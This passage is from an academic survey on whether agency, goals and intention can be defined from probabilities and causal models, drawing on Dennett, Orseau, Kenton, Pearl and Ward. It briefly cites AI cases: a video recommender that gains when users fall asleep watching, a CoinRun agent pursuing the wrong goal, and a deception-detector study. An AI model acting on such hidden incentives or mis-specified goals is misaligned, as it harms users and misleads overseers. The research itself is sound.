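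Dennett treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour that let us predict it with less calculation. Someone who tracks gliders in the Game of Life can predict a large grid without calculating every cell, at the risk of an occasional error when something hits a glider. Describing people by what they want works the same way. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them correct.

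This rules out the lectern, because attributing beliefs to it doesn't shorten the description of its behavior. It also explains the problem with the teleo-environments that McGregor and colleagues construct. Such an environment checks each action against the system's policy, so an observer has to describe the policy before describing the environment. By contrast, someone who knows a maze can work out all of a mouse's moves from the single fact that it wants the cheese.

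But length doesn't show which part of a description to call a goal. Once an observer has a short description of some behaviour, a description of a reward for behaving that way is almost as short, and Armstrong and Mindermann use this in their argument. Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite this requirement in *AI Wellbeing* to explain why thermometers need not count as believers. Applying it means comparing the description in terms of beliefs and desires with a rival that mentions no goals.

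### Agents compared with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system that chooses outputs to achieve a goal. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs given the inputs, averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and M_device is the same average for devices.

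Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, giving 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. An agent wants one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it, with some rate of error. They averaged over the error rates and over random versions of the devices. They reported the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

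| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly agree with common sense. The direct route favours an agent over a device by odds of more than 900 to 1, and even the clumsy route favours an agent because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither hypothesis explains random movement well, but the device hypothesis explains it slightly better.

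The verdicts also depend on the observer's assumptions. An observer who initially believed that only one system in a thousand is an agent would end up almost undecided about the direct route. The triangle that changed its goal counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. When they required a single goal throughout, the agent score worsened from 30.3 to 92.1, and the triangle was classified as a device.

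The list of goals matters even more. Circling counts as device-like partly because no goal on the list makes it sensible. Suppose the observer adds a fifth, equally likely goal, under which each of the 25 circling moves is the single best move. By Orseau and colleagues' formula, that goal alone gives the observed moves a probability of 1/5 × 1/26. The agent score then falls from 37.5 to 4.9 or less, and the circling triangle clearly counts as an agent. The observer can object that this goal was designed to fit the moves and should start with a lower probability. If each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its initial probability, the triangle counts as a device again once the circling goal takes more than about 21 bits to describe. The verdict then depends on the language the observer uses to describe goals.

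Orseau and colleagues consider using all computable devices, weighted by program length, so that nobody has to list the candidates. But some of those programs calculate what an agent would do, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed length to the program, however long one watches the agent. Penalising long computing times as well reduces this problem, but the penalty doesn't count the agent hypothesis's planning, so everything may begin to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals. An intentional description is most useful to an observer who finds computation difficult, as any human does when predicting a chess computer.

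A thermostat remains a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. For AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go without searching ahead, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while the goal can be stated in a few words.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

A verdict of "agent" or "device" leaves out how strongly behaviour points towards a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for this. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer calculates the score as follows:

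1. For each possible rate of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours predicts the mouse best. Here it is moving towards the cheese 80% of the time.
3. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's moves, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
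4. Subtract the same average for a fair coin, ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is 0.19. This score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the mouse is aiming at the cheese rather than moving at random. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

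The score compares behaviour with random behaviour, not with a device, so a thermostat that always sets its switch correctly scores the same 0.69 as the perfect mouse. The score therefore leaves Orseau and colleagues' question unanswered. It does fall, as it should, when a goal becomes easier. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell because more policies succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of aiming. When the observer could also consider other goals, the score stayed high because the policy headed for the nearest squares, which fitted a narrower goal.

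The observer must still decide which variables the goal could concern. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues exclude actions. If the observer doesn't measure the variable that the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires trying other policies in the same environment, so observation alone isn't enough.

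Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that problems of this kind are inescapable. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering about, and both score zero. That score is reasonable as a measure of evidence, but the first mouse still wants cheese. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Whether its choices affect the outcome depends on how finely the observer distinguishes outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. If two mice compete, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

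Changing the circumstances can answer some of these questions. One could replace the cheese with other food, or feed the mouse first. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Such tests narrow down the possible interpretations, but an observer can always imagine two goals that would lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has tried.

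Another option is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that too many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. That conclusion is hasty, because how well a model fits a system can itself be an objective fact.

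### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues accept that agency as a whole is relative to an observer's choices. Drawing on work in philosophy and biology, they list four marks of agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer can test for each mark only after making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

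- A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can count as aiming at 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones.
- A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

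Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. The argument is most convincing for goals, where the trivial attributions support it, and less convincing for boundaries. Choosing a boundary may only determine which system is under discussion, and a system's properties aren't relative just because the boundary could be drawn in many ways.

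If agency depends on a frame of reference, the question "Is this system an agent?" is incomplete in the same way as "How fast is this train moving?" Physicists can still state facts about speed in terms of positions and times, because they specify the frame. A reduction of agency could do the same by defining "agent relative to frame F" instead of "agent". Orseau and colleagues' experiment shows how this might work. Once the observer has chosen the possible devices, the possible goals and their initial probabilities, simple arithmetic on the system's behaviour determines whether to classify it as an agent. Chalmers similarly treats implementation as a relation between a system and a particular automaton.

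Physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames, but nobody has such rules for agency. It would help to know that some verdicts hold across a wide range of frames, as one would expect for a person and perhaps for a stone, and that only cases like the thermostat change with small adjustments. One additional goal turns the circling triangle into an agent, which suggests that the range needs careful limits.

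A more serious difficulty is that part of the frame may depend on someone's goals. A boundary is a division of the variables, and a class of changes that count as adaptation is a set of possible policies, so both can be defined without mentioning anyone's mind. The principle for choosing meaningful goals is harder to define this way. If it selects goals that are useful to an observer, and "useful" means serving what the observer wants, then one agent's goals are defined in terms of another's. A reductionist can avoid this circle by specifying the observer as a process too, with a certain memory, a limited amount of computing and a score for accurate predictions. The frame is then one more parameter, and agency and intention can still be reduced to relations between variables, but only relative to that frame. Someone who thinks that people would have goals even if nobody could interpret them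 will object that this parameter does not belong in the definition at all.

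## Whether probabilities are enough or causes are needed

A system's behaviour is optimal for a goal only if no other behaviour would have served the goal better. That comparison involves actions the system never takes, but a stochastic process gives only the probabilities of what does happen. Two systems could therefore be described by the same stochastic process and still differ in how well they serve their goals.

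### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about variables into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) links to seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor who asks what a symptom reveals about a disease is asking which things occur together. Someone who asks whether aspirin would cure a headache is asking about the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Someone who took aspirin and asks whether their headache would have gone without it is asking a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions usually concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already happened.

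All three kinds of question have definite answers in a structural causal model. Such a model contains hidden variables, with a probability for each combination of their values, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from hidden variables and other observed ones. The three levels use the model in different ways:

- To find what an observer would see, run the functions and add up the probabilities.
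- To find the effect of an intervention, replace one variable's function with a fixed value, leave the other functions alone, and run the model again. The result is written P(Y | do(X = x)).
- To answer a counterfactual question, keep only the hidden values that fit what actually happened, then run those with the replaced function.

Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If the person instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

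Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example in which confusing the levels would lead to more deaths. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would. A question at the third level is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it, and the answer is about 2%.

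Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the answers at one level almost never settle the answers at a higher level. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a counterpart in which the set of exceptions is topologically small, or "meager".

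Observed probabilities alone never determine the effects of interventions. For any model in which some observed variables depend on others, one can build a second model in which a single hidden variable sets them all. The second model gives the same observed probabilities, but intervening on one of its observed variables never changes another. Knowing the order of events does not rule this model out, because the hidden variable can take its value before everything else.

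### Two heated rooms with the same statistics

The heated room shows why this matters for agency. Its controller turns the heater on only when the room is cold, so observing the process can't show what would happen if the heater were on while the room was in range. Two worlds could differ only in this respect. In world A, heating a room already in range makes it hot with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in range, while in world B the heated room is certain to stay in range.

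Everything else is the same in both worlds. As before, a heated cold room gets into range with probability 0.9, and an unheated room in range turns cold with probability 0.3. An unheated hot room returns to range with probability 0.9. A cold room without heating stays cold, and a hot room with heating stays hot. Because the controller never heats a room in range, every sequence of room states and heater settings has the same probability in A as in B, so the two worlds produce the same stochastic process. In both, the room is in range 75% of the time.

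Now suppose the goal is to keep the room in range for as much of the time as possible. In world A, no controller can do better than 75%, even one with a perfect memory. When the room is out of range, its chance of returning at the next step is at most 0.9, whatever the heater does. When it is in range, its chance of leaving is 0.3 with the heater off and 0.8 with it on, so it is at least 0.3. Entries and exits balance over a long period, so the share p of time in range must satisfy

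0.3 × p ≤ 0.9 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≤ 0.75. A controller that kept the heater on unless the room was hot would manage only 0.9/1.7, or about 53%.

In world B, a controller that simply left the heater on would soon bring the room into range and keep it there, so in the long run the room would be in range 100% of the time. The existing controller is therefore as good as possible in A, but in B it misses a quarter of the time the room could be in range. The process is the same in both worlds, so it does not determine whether the controller could be improved. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats models that fit the same history but differ under intervention as small instances of the hierarchy theorem.

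Observation could distinguish A from B if the controller were less reliable. If it accidentally heated a room in range once in a thousand times, the room would turn hot after 80% of these mistakes in A and after none in B. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) states more generally that observed probabilities determine the effects of interventions if one already knows which variables directly affect which, and if every action sometimes occurs in every situation. The heated room example fails only the second condition, because the controller never heats a room in range.

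The first requirement is itself causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues cite an adage for this, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Suppose bright sunshine both disturbs the controller's sensor and overheats the room. The slips would then come before hot spells even if the heater had no part in causing the heat, and an observer who did not know about the sun could mistake world B for world A.

### What a transducer already contains

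The earlier definitions of belief and goal start from a transducer, which contains more than a joint distribution because it also specifies responses to inputs that never arrive. For instance, the controller's policy includes what it would do if someone put it in a hot room.

One can also describe the room as a transducer that takes heater settings as inputs and produces temperatures as outputs. The rooms in A and B are different transducers, even though connecting either one to the controller produces the same process. A reductionist who includes the transducers for both the controller and the room can say whether the controller is optimal, but has added information about interventions to the base of the reduction.

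The definitions by Biehl and Virgo and by McGregor and colleagues require such information only about the system itself. The observer invents the environment, including the effects of actions the system never takes, so an attribution can be valid without anyone knowing whether the real room is A or B. This is enough to establish what the controller's behaviour would be optimal for, but not that the controller is good at pursuing a goal in its actual environment.

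Transducers also leave some counterfactual questions open. Suppose two devices each receive a 0 or a 1 at each step and toss a hidden fair coin marked 0 and 1. The first outputs the result of the toss. The second outputs 1 if the toss matches the input and 0 if it does not. Both output 1 half the time for each input, so they are the same transducer. But if the input on a particular occasion had been different, the first device would have given the same output and the second would have given the opposite one. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same pair of mechanisms for a patient who took a treatment and died. No experiment on the treatment's effects can show whether the patient would have died anyway or would have survived without it, although the difference matters a good deal to anyone assigning blame.

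### Agents as systems that would adapt

If agency depends on what would happen under other circumstances, one could define it by that dependence. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in its actions' effects. They trace the idea to Dennett's view that reasons move agents. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

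Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It aims left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse aims right, it reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it aims left, the probability is 0.30.

An ordinary causal model of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position gives the chance of slipping, and the one for the cheese gives the chance that it is on the right. An experimenter can then change the ice or the placing of the cheese and see whether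 the decision rule changes:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it aims right | Success if it aims left | Best aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

On very slippery ice, a mouse that wants cheese on the right should aim left and count on slipping. If the mouse's rule follows the last column, it responds both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese. Two further tests show what it is after:

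1. Is the variable valued for itself? Cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so there is no corresponding link to cut, and the mouse's response to the cheese counts as a response to a goal.
2. Does the system respond because of what its own behaviour brings about? Arrange things so that the mouse's choice has no effect on its position. A mouse that adapts for the sake of consequences now has no reason to adjust its aim and stops doing so.

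The second test excludes some responses that only look purposeful. Suppose a stream carries rocks of all sizes into a pipe until one jams. A wider pipe ends up with a bigger rock, so the rock's size follows the pipe's width. But it would still do so if a pump kept the flow of water constant whether or not a rock was in the way, so the rock's size does not depend on the rock's effect on the flow.

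Kenton and colleagues require that the system be aware of the changes, which seems to bring belief back into a definition that was meant to do without it, but they define awareness by behaviour. The experimenter puts the mouse back in the middle square many times, and the mouse can learn from earlier trials. It can adjust to a change in a mechanism, because that change lasts through all the trials. It can't adjust to an intervention on an ordinary variable, such as a push to the left, which affects a single trial after the learning is over. For creatures that learn by repetition, the definition therefore no longer needs a mental term. But people can also adapt after being told about a change, and a purely causal account of that would have to explain how the words carry the information.

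Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on these experiments correctly identifies every decision and every goal under strict conditions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule for responding to its causes. Other conditions restrict how decisions connect to goals, and one of them excludes agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant both work towards the person's goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can identify ideal agents where they exist, but not that everything that passes the tests is an agent.

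The procedure also identifies which variable the mouse cares about, but not which value the mouse wants it to have. A mouse that always avoided cheese would respond to the same changes in the opposite direction, so the procedure would produce the same diagram.

### The rock, the thermostat and its designers

The definition clearly classifies cases that were awkward for optimality. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so that no other size would reduce the flow more. The rock would have been the same size if someone had made the pipe wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices uses only a system's actual behaviour, and so may misclassify such a rock as an agent. They add that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that mentioning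 a goal cannot shorten the description.

Testing for adaptation gets around the theorem that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal in some teleo-environment, because it compares behaviour across several environments. But the learning mouse also has a single fixed policy, which takes in the results of all past trials and gives the next move, and the theorem applies to that policy too. The difference between the mouse and the rock therefore depends on dividing the mouse's behaviour into a rule for each trial and a slower process that changes the rule. Abel and colleagues regarded such a division as the observer's choice. Repeated trials make it less arbitrary, since an experimenter can measure the rule once it has stopped changing, but they do not help with an animal whose rule never stops changing.

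A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Exchanging world A for world B is the same kind of change, and the thermostat would not respond to that either. If its designers had known they were in world B and wanted only to keep the room in range, they would have built a controller that left the heater on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The training process adapts to a change in the environment, but the frozen policy it produces does not.

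This explains why people are tempted to say that a thermostat "wants" a warm room, but it may attribute too much agency to the thermostat. A doorstop would also have had a different shape if its makers had known that the gap under the door was larger. In both cases the makers do all the adapting, and it is not obvious that the makers and their product together form a further agent. Kenton and colleagues, however, hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

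In an essay in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, with speed as one of its dimensions. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat at once, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. On this view, one can say that a thermostat and its makers adapt slowly, at the pace of product design, without deciding whether they form an agent. This replaces a definition with a scale and leaves open how much adaptation is enough for agency.

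### Dependence on the choice of variables

The outcome of Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on which variables the model includes. If the mouse's model leaves out the cheese, it has nothing beyond the mouse's position to explain why the mouse responds to the ice. Position then counts as the goal, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice instead, position counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the frame, meaning the set of variables in the model. The number of agents can change too. One common design for a learning system has a part that picks actions and a part that predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of such a system shows two agents with different goals, and a coarser model shows one.

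An agent can even have no agency in a model that includes too few variables. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

This kind of relativity is less troubling than the freedom to invent goals, because adding a variable can correct an earlier verdict. Once the model includes the cheese, an experiment shows that the mouse's position was only a means to it. An experiment could also answer Rajcic and Søgaard's question of whether a mouse wants cheese or relief from hunger. One could add hunger as a variable and break the link between eating and feeling full. If the mouse then stopped adjusting to where the cheese was, the cheese had been a means. But more variables can always be added, so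 a verdict that something is wanted for its own sake is always provisional.

Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. Setting the variables is easy in a computer simulation but much harder elsewhere. To run the full procedure on a person, an experimenter would have to impose a decision rule on them and change the consequences of their actions.

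### Do causes depend on agents?

A definition of agency in terms of causes would be circular if causes were defined in terms of agents, as some philosophers have proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They express this with the "agent probability" of B given A, which is the probability that B would have if someone chose to make A happen. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. But moving the needle by hand does not make a storm more likely, so the needle is not a cause of storms.

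Combining this with Kenton and colleagues' definition is circular. An agent is a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects, and the effects of an action are whatever a free agent could bring about by performing it. Menzies and Price avoid circularity in their own theory by starting from experience. They hold that people know from an early age what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and that they can know this without needing the concept of a cause. Someone who wants to reduce agency to relations between variables cannot start there, because the reduction also has to explain the experience of acting.

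The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that free action is the wrong starting point even for a theory of causes. An experimenter could read the air pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match it. The needle would then go on predicting storms without causing them. Similarly, a doctor who freely gives patients a useless drug may help them recover through the placebo effect. In both cases the action is free but is a bad experiment. Woodward therefore lists what makes a change I in a variable X a proper intervention for finding out whether X causes Y:

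1. I alone determines the value of X, overriding its usual causes.
2. I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X, as the doctor's attention does.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I, as the air pressure does when the experimenter copies it.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

None of these four conditions requires a person, a choice or a goal. A passing lorry that jolted the barometer's needle could satisfy them all. A human action may satisfy them too, but because of its causes and effects, not because someone chose it.

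Causes that nobody can manipulate are a further difficulty for Menzies and Price. They suggest that we can call the friction between continental plates a cause of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake because its intrinsic features resemble those of the models of moving plates that seismologists do manipulate. Woodward points out that small models often behave differently from the real thing, because some processes only become important on a large scale. The model has to resemble the real plates in having the same causes at work, and describing that resemblance already requires the idea of a cause. The very early universe is a harder case, since it was too hot for any agent to exist.

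Price has also defended agency as part of an account of how people use causal language. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that the link with agency cannot fully describe when people use such language. Even if Price were right about language, it would not follow that defining agency in terms of causes is circular. Children may learn what "hot" means by touching things, yet physicists can define temperature without mentioning skin. Similarly, people might acquire the concept of a cause by acting and later use it to define what an agent is.

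The four conditions in Woodward's reply use the word "cause" or an equivalent throughout, so they cannot reduce causes to something that is not causal. Woodward argues that they are still informative, since one can check whether I is a proper intervention without knowing whether X causes Y. For example, an observer can know that the lorry has nothing to do with the air pressure before finding out whether barometer needles produce storms. But the observer must always know some causal facts to discover others.

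This still allows agency to be reduced to relations between variables, but the reduction needs more than one stochastic process. Each intervention on a system yields its own joint distribution, so a causal model amounts to a family of stochastic processes, one for each way of setting the variables from outside. Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency refers only to relations within such a family, provided that the family includes interventions on the mechanisms. The process that an observer records is one member of the family and, as worlds A and B show, does not determine the others.

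## Intentions, side effects and deviant causes

Every action has many effects. People who train for a sport, for example, get fitter, lose weight and may win medals. An observer who knew all these effects would still not know which ones the athletes were trying to bring about. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends, and proposes interfering with an effect to see whether the action changes. Suppose officials barred a random half of the athletes from competitions. If those athletes kept training as much as the others, then winning medals was not among their reasons for training.

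### Three kinds of intention

This experiment concerns only one of the things that people call intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three:

- Intentional action: someone types a word on purpose.
- The intention with which someone acts: they type the word in order to finish an essay.
- Intention for the future: they intend to review a book that they have not yet opened.

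Davidson's early reduction of intention to desire and belief covered the first two, because it redescribed an action in terms of the desire and belief behind it. He later accepted that this could not work for the unopened book, because there is no action yet to redescribe. Some followers of Anscombe still hope to do without a separate state of intending, and say that a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing it, even if no step is visible. This view has trouble with mistakes, because someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn still has the intention, but is no longer on the way to fulfilling it.

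A definition of intended effects also leaves out some actions that people call intentional. A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, and he keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wants to harm anyone nor pumps for that purpose.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and that one textbook called trying to define it "the road to hell". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) consider only the intention with which an agent acts. In the first version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

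In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is worth 60 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he is certain that the fire will reach it.

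The first version fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If one benefit were guaranteed without a donation, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still donate. The first version therefore implies that she intends none of the three. If two benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would not donate. Under Ward and colleagues' second version, an agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test and no smaller part of the set also passes. Each benefit belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which Alice will also receive, belongs to no such set, because any set that passes with it would pass without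 it. Oddly, the definition implies in this example that Alice intends each benefit, and any two of them, but not all three together, because two are already enough.

The third version deals with luck. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Suppose a signal gets through 80% of the time, and otherwise the submarine picks one of two directions at random. The spy succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the spy sent the opposite signal, the probability would be 0.1. Now suppose the submarine were guaranteed to hit the mines whenever a signal got through, whichever signal the spy sent. The opposite signal would then also succeed with probability 0.9. So the spy intends the submarine to hit the mines in the cases where a signal gets through, but not in the cases where it hits them by chance. Ward and colleagues call each way the hidden variables can turn out a setting,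 and they require the set of settings in which the outcome is guaranteed, too, to be as small as possible.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in a set Y, in the settings W, if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed in W to the values it would have under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies this. Every outcome in Y then counts as intended in the settings that W lists for it. The letter E stands for the expected value according to the agent's own causal model.

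The formula does not mention intention. It needs a causal model in the role of belief and a utility function in the role of desire. It therefore defines the intention with which someone acts in terms of belief and desire, as Davidson's early theory tried to do. That intention is only as definite as the utility function that an observer attributes to the agent.

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The older definition uses a similar test to identify the variables that an agent means to affect. The agent then intends those variables to take the values it likes best among those it thinks possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, since the surgeon preferred that the patient survive. It gives the wrong answer when the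 best result is outside the agent's control. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running, although it cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the older definition, the program intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, whereas under the new one it intends only the viewing that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent's decision is always a cause, in the agent's own model, of whatever it intentionally causes.

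Ward and colleagues' definition shares another problem with the older one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. Studying costs her 1, and she values the grades and the job at 10 each. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. The smallest set that passes the test is therefore the grades alone, so by this definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for her sense of accomplishment to separate what she values about the grades from their use as a means. Ward and colleagues keep the requirement of a smallest set, so their definition needs the same remedy. What an agent intends thus depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues found for goals.

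### Testing for intention from outside

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the observer's causal model matches the system's own, the system chooses the best policy under every intervention, and it departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Without the last condition, Bob might go on burning garages out of habit when he had nothing to gain, and the observer would miss his original intention.

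One program was trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. To show that getting the coin was no part of the reason, Ward and colleagues would have had to check every set of outcomes containing the coin, which was not practical. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so it did intend to get the coin.

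Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In a second test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

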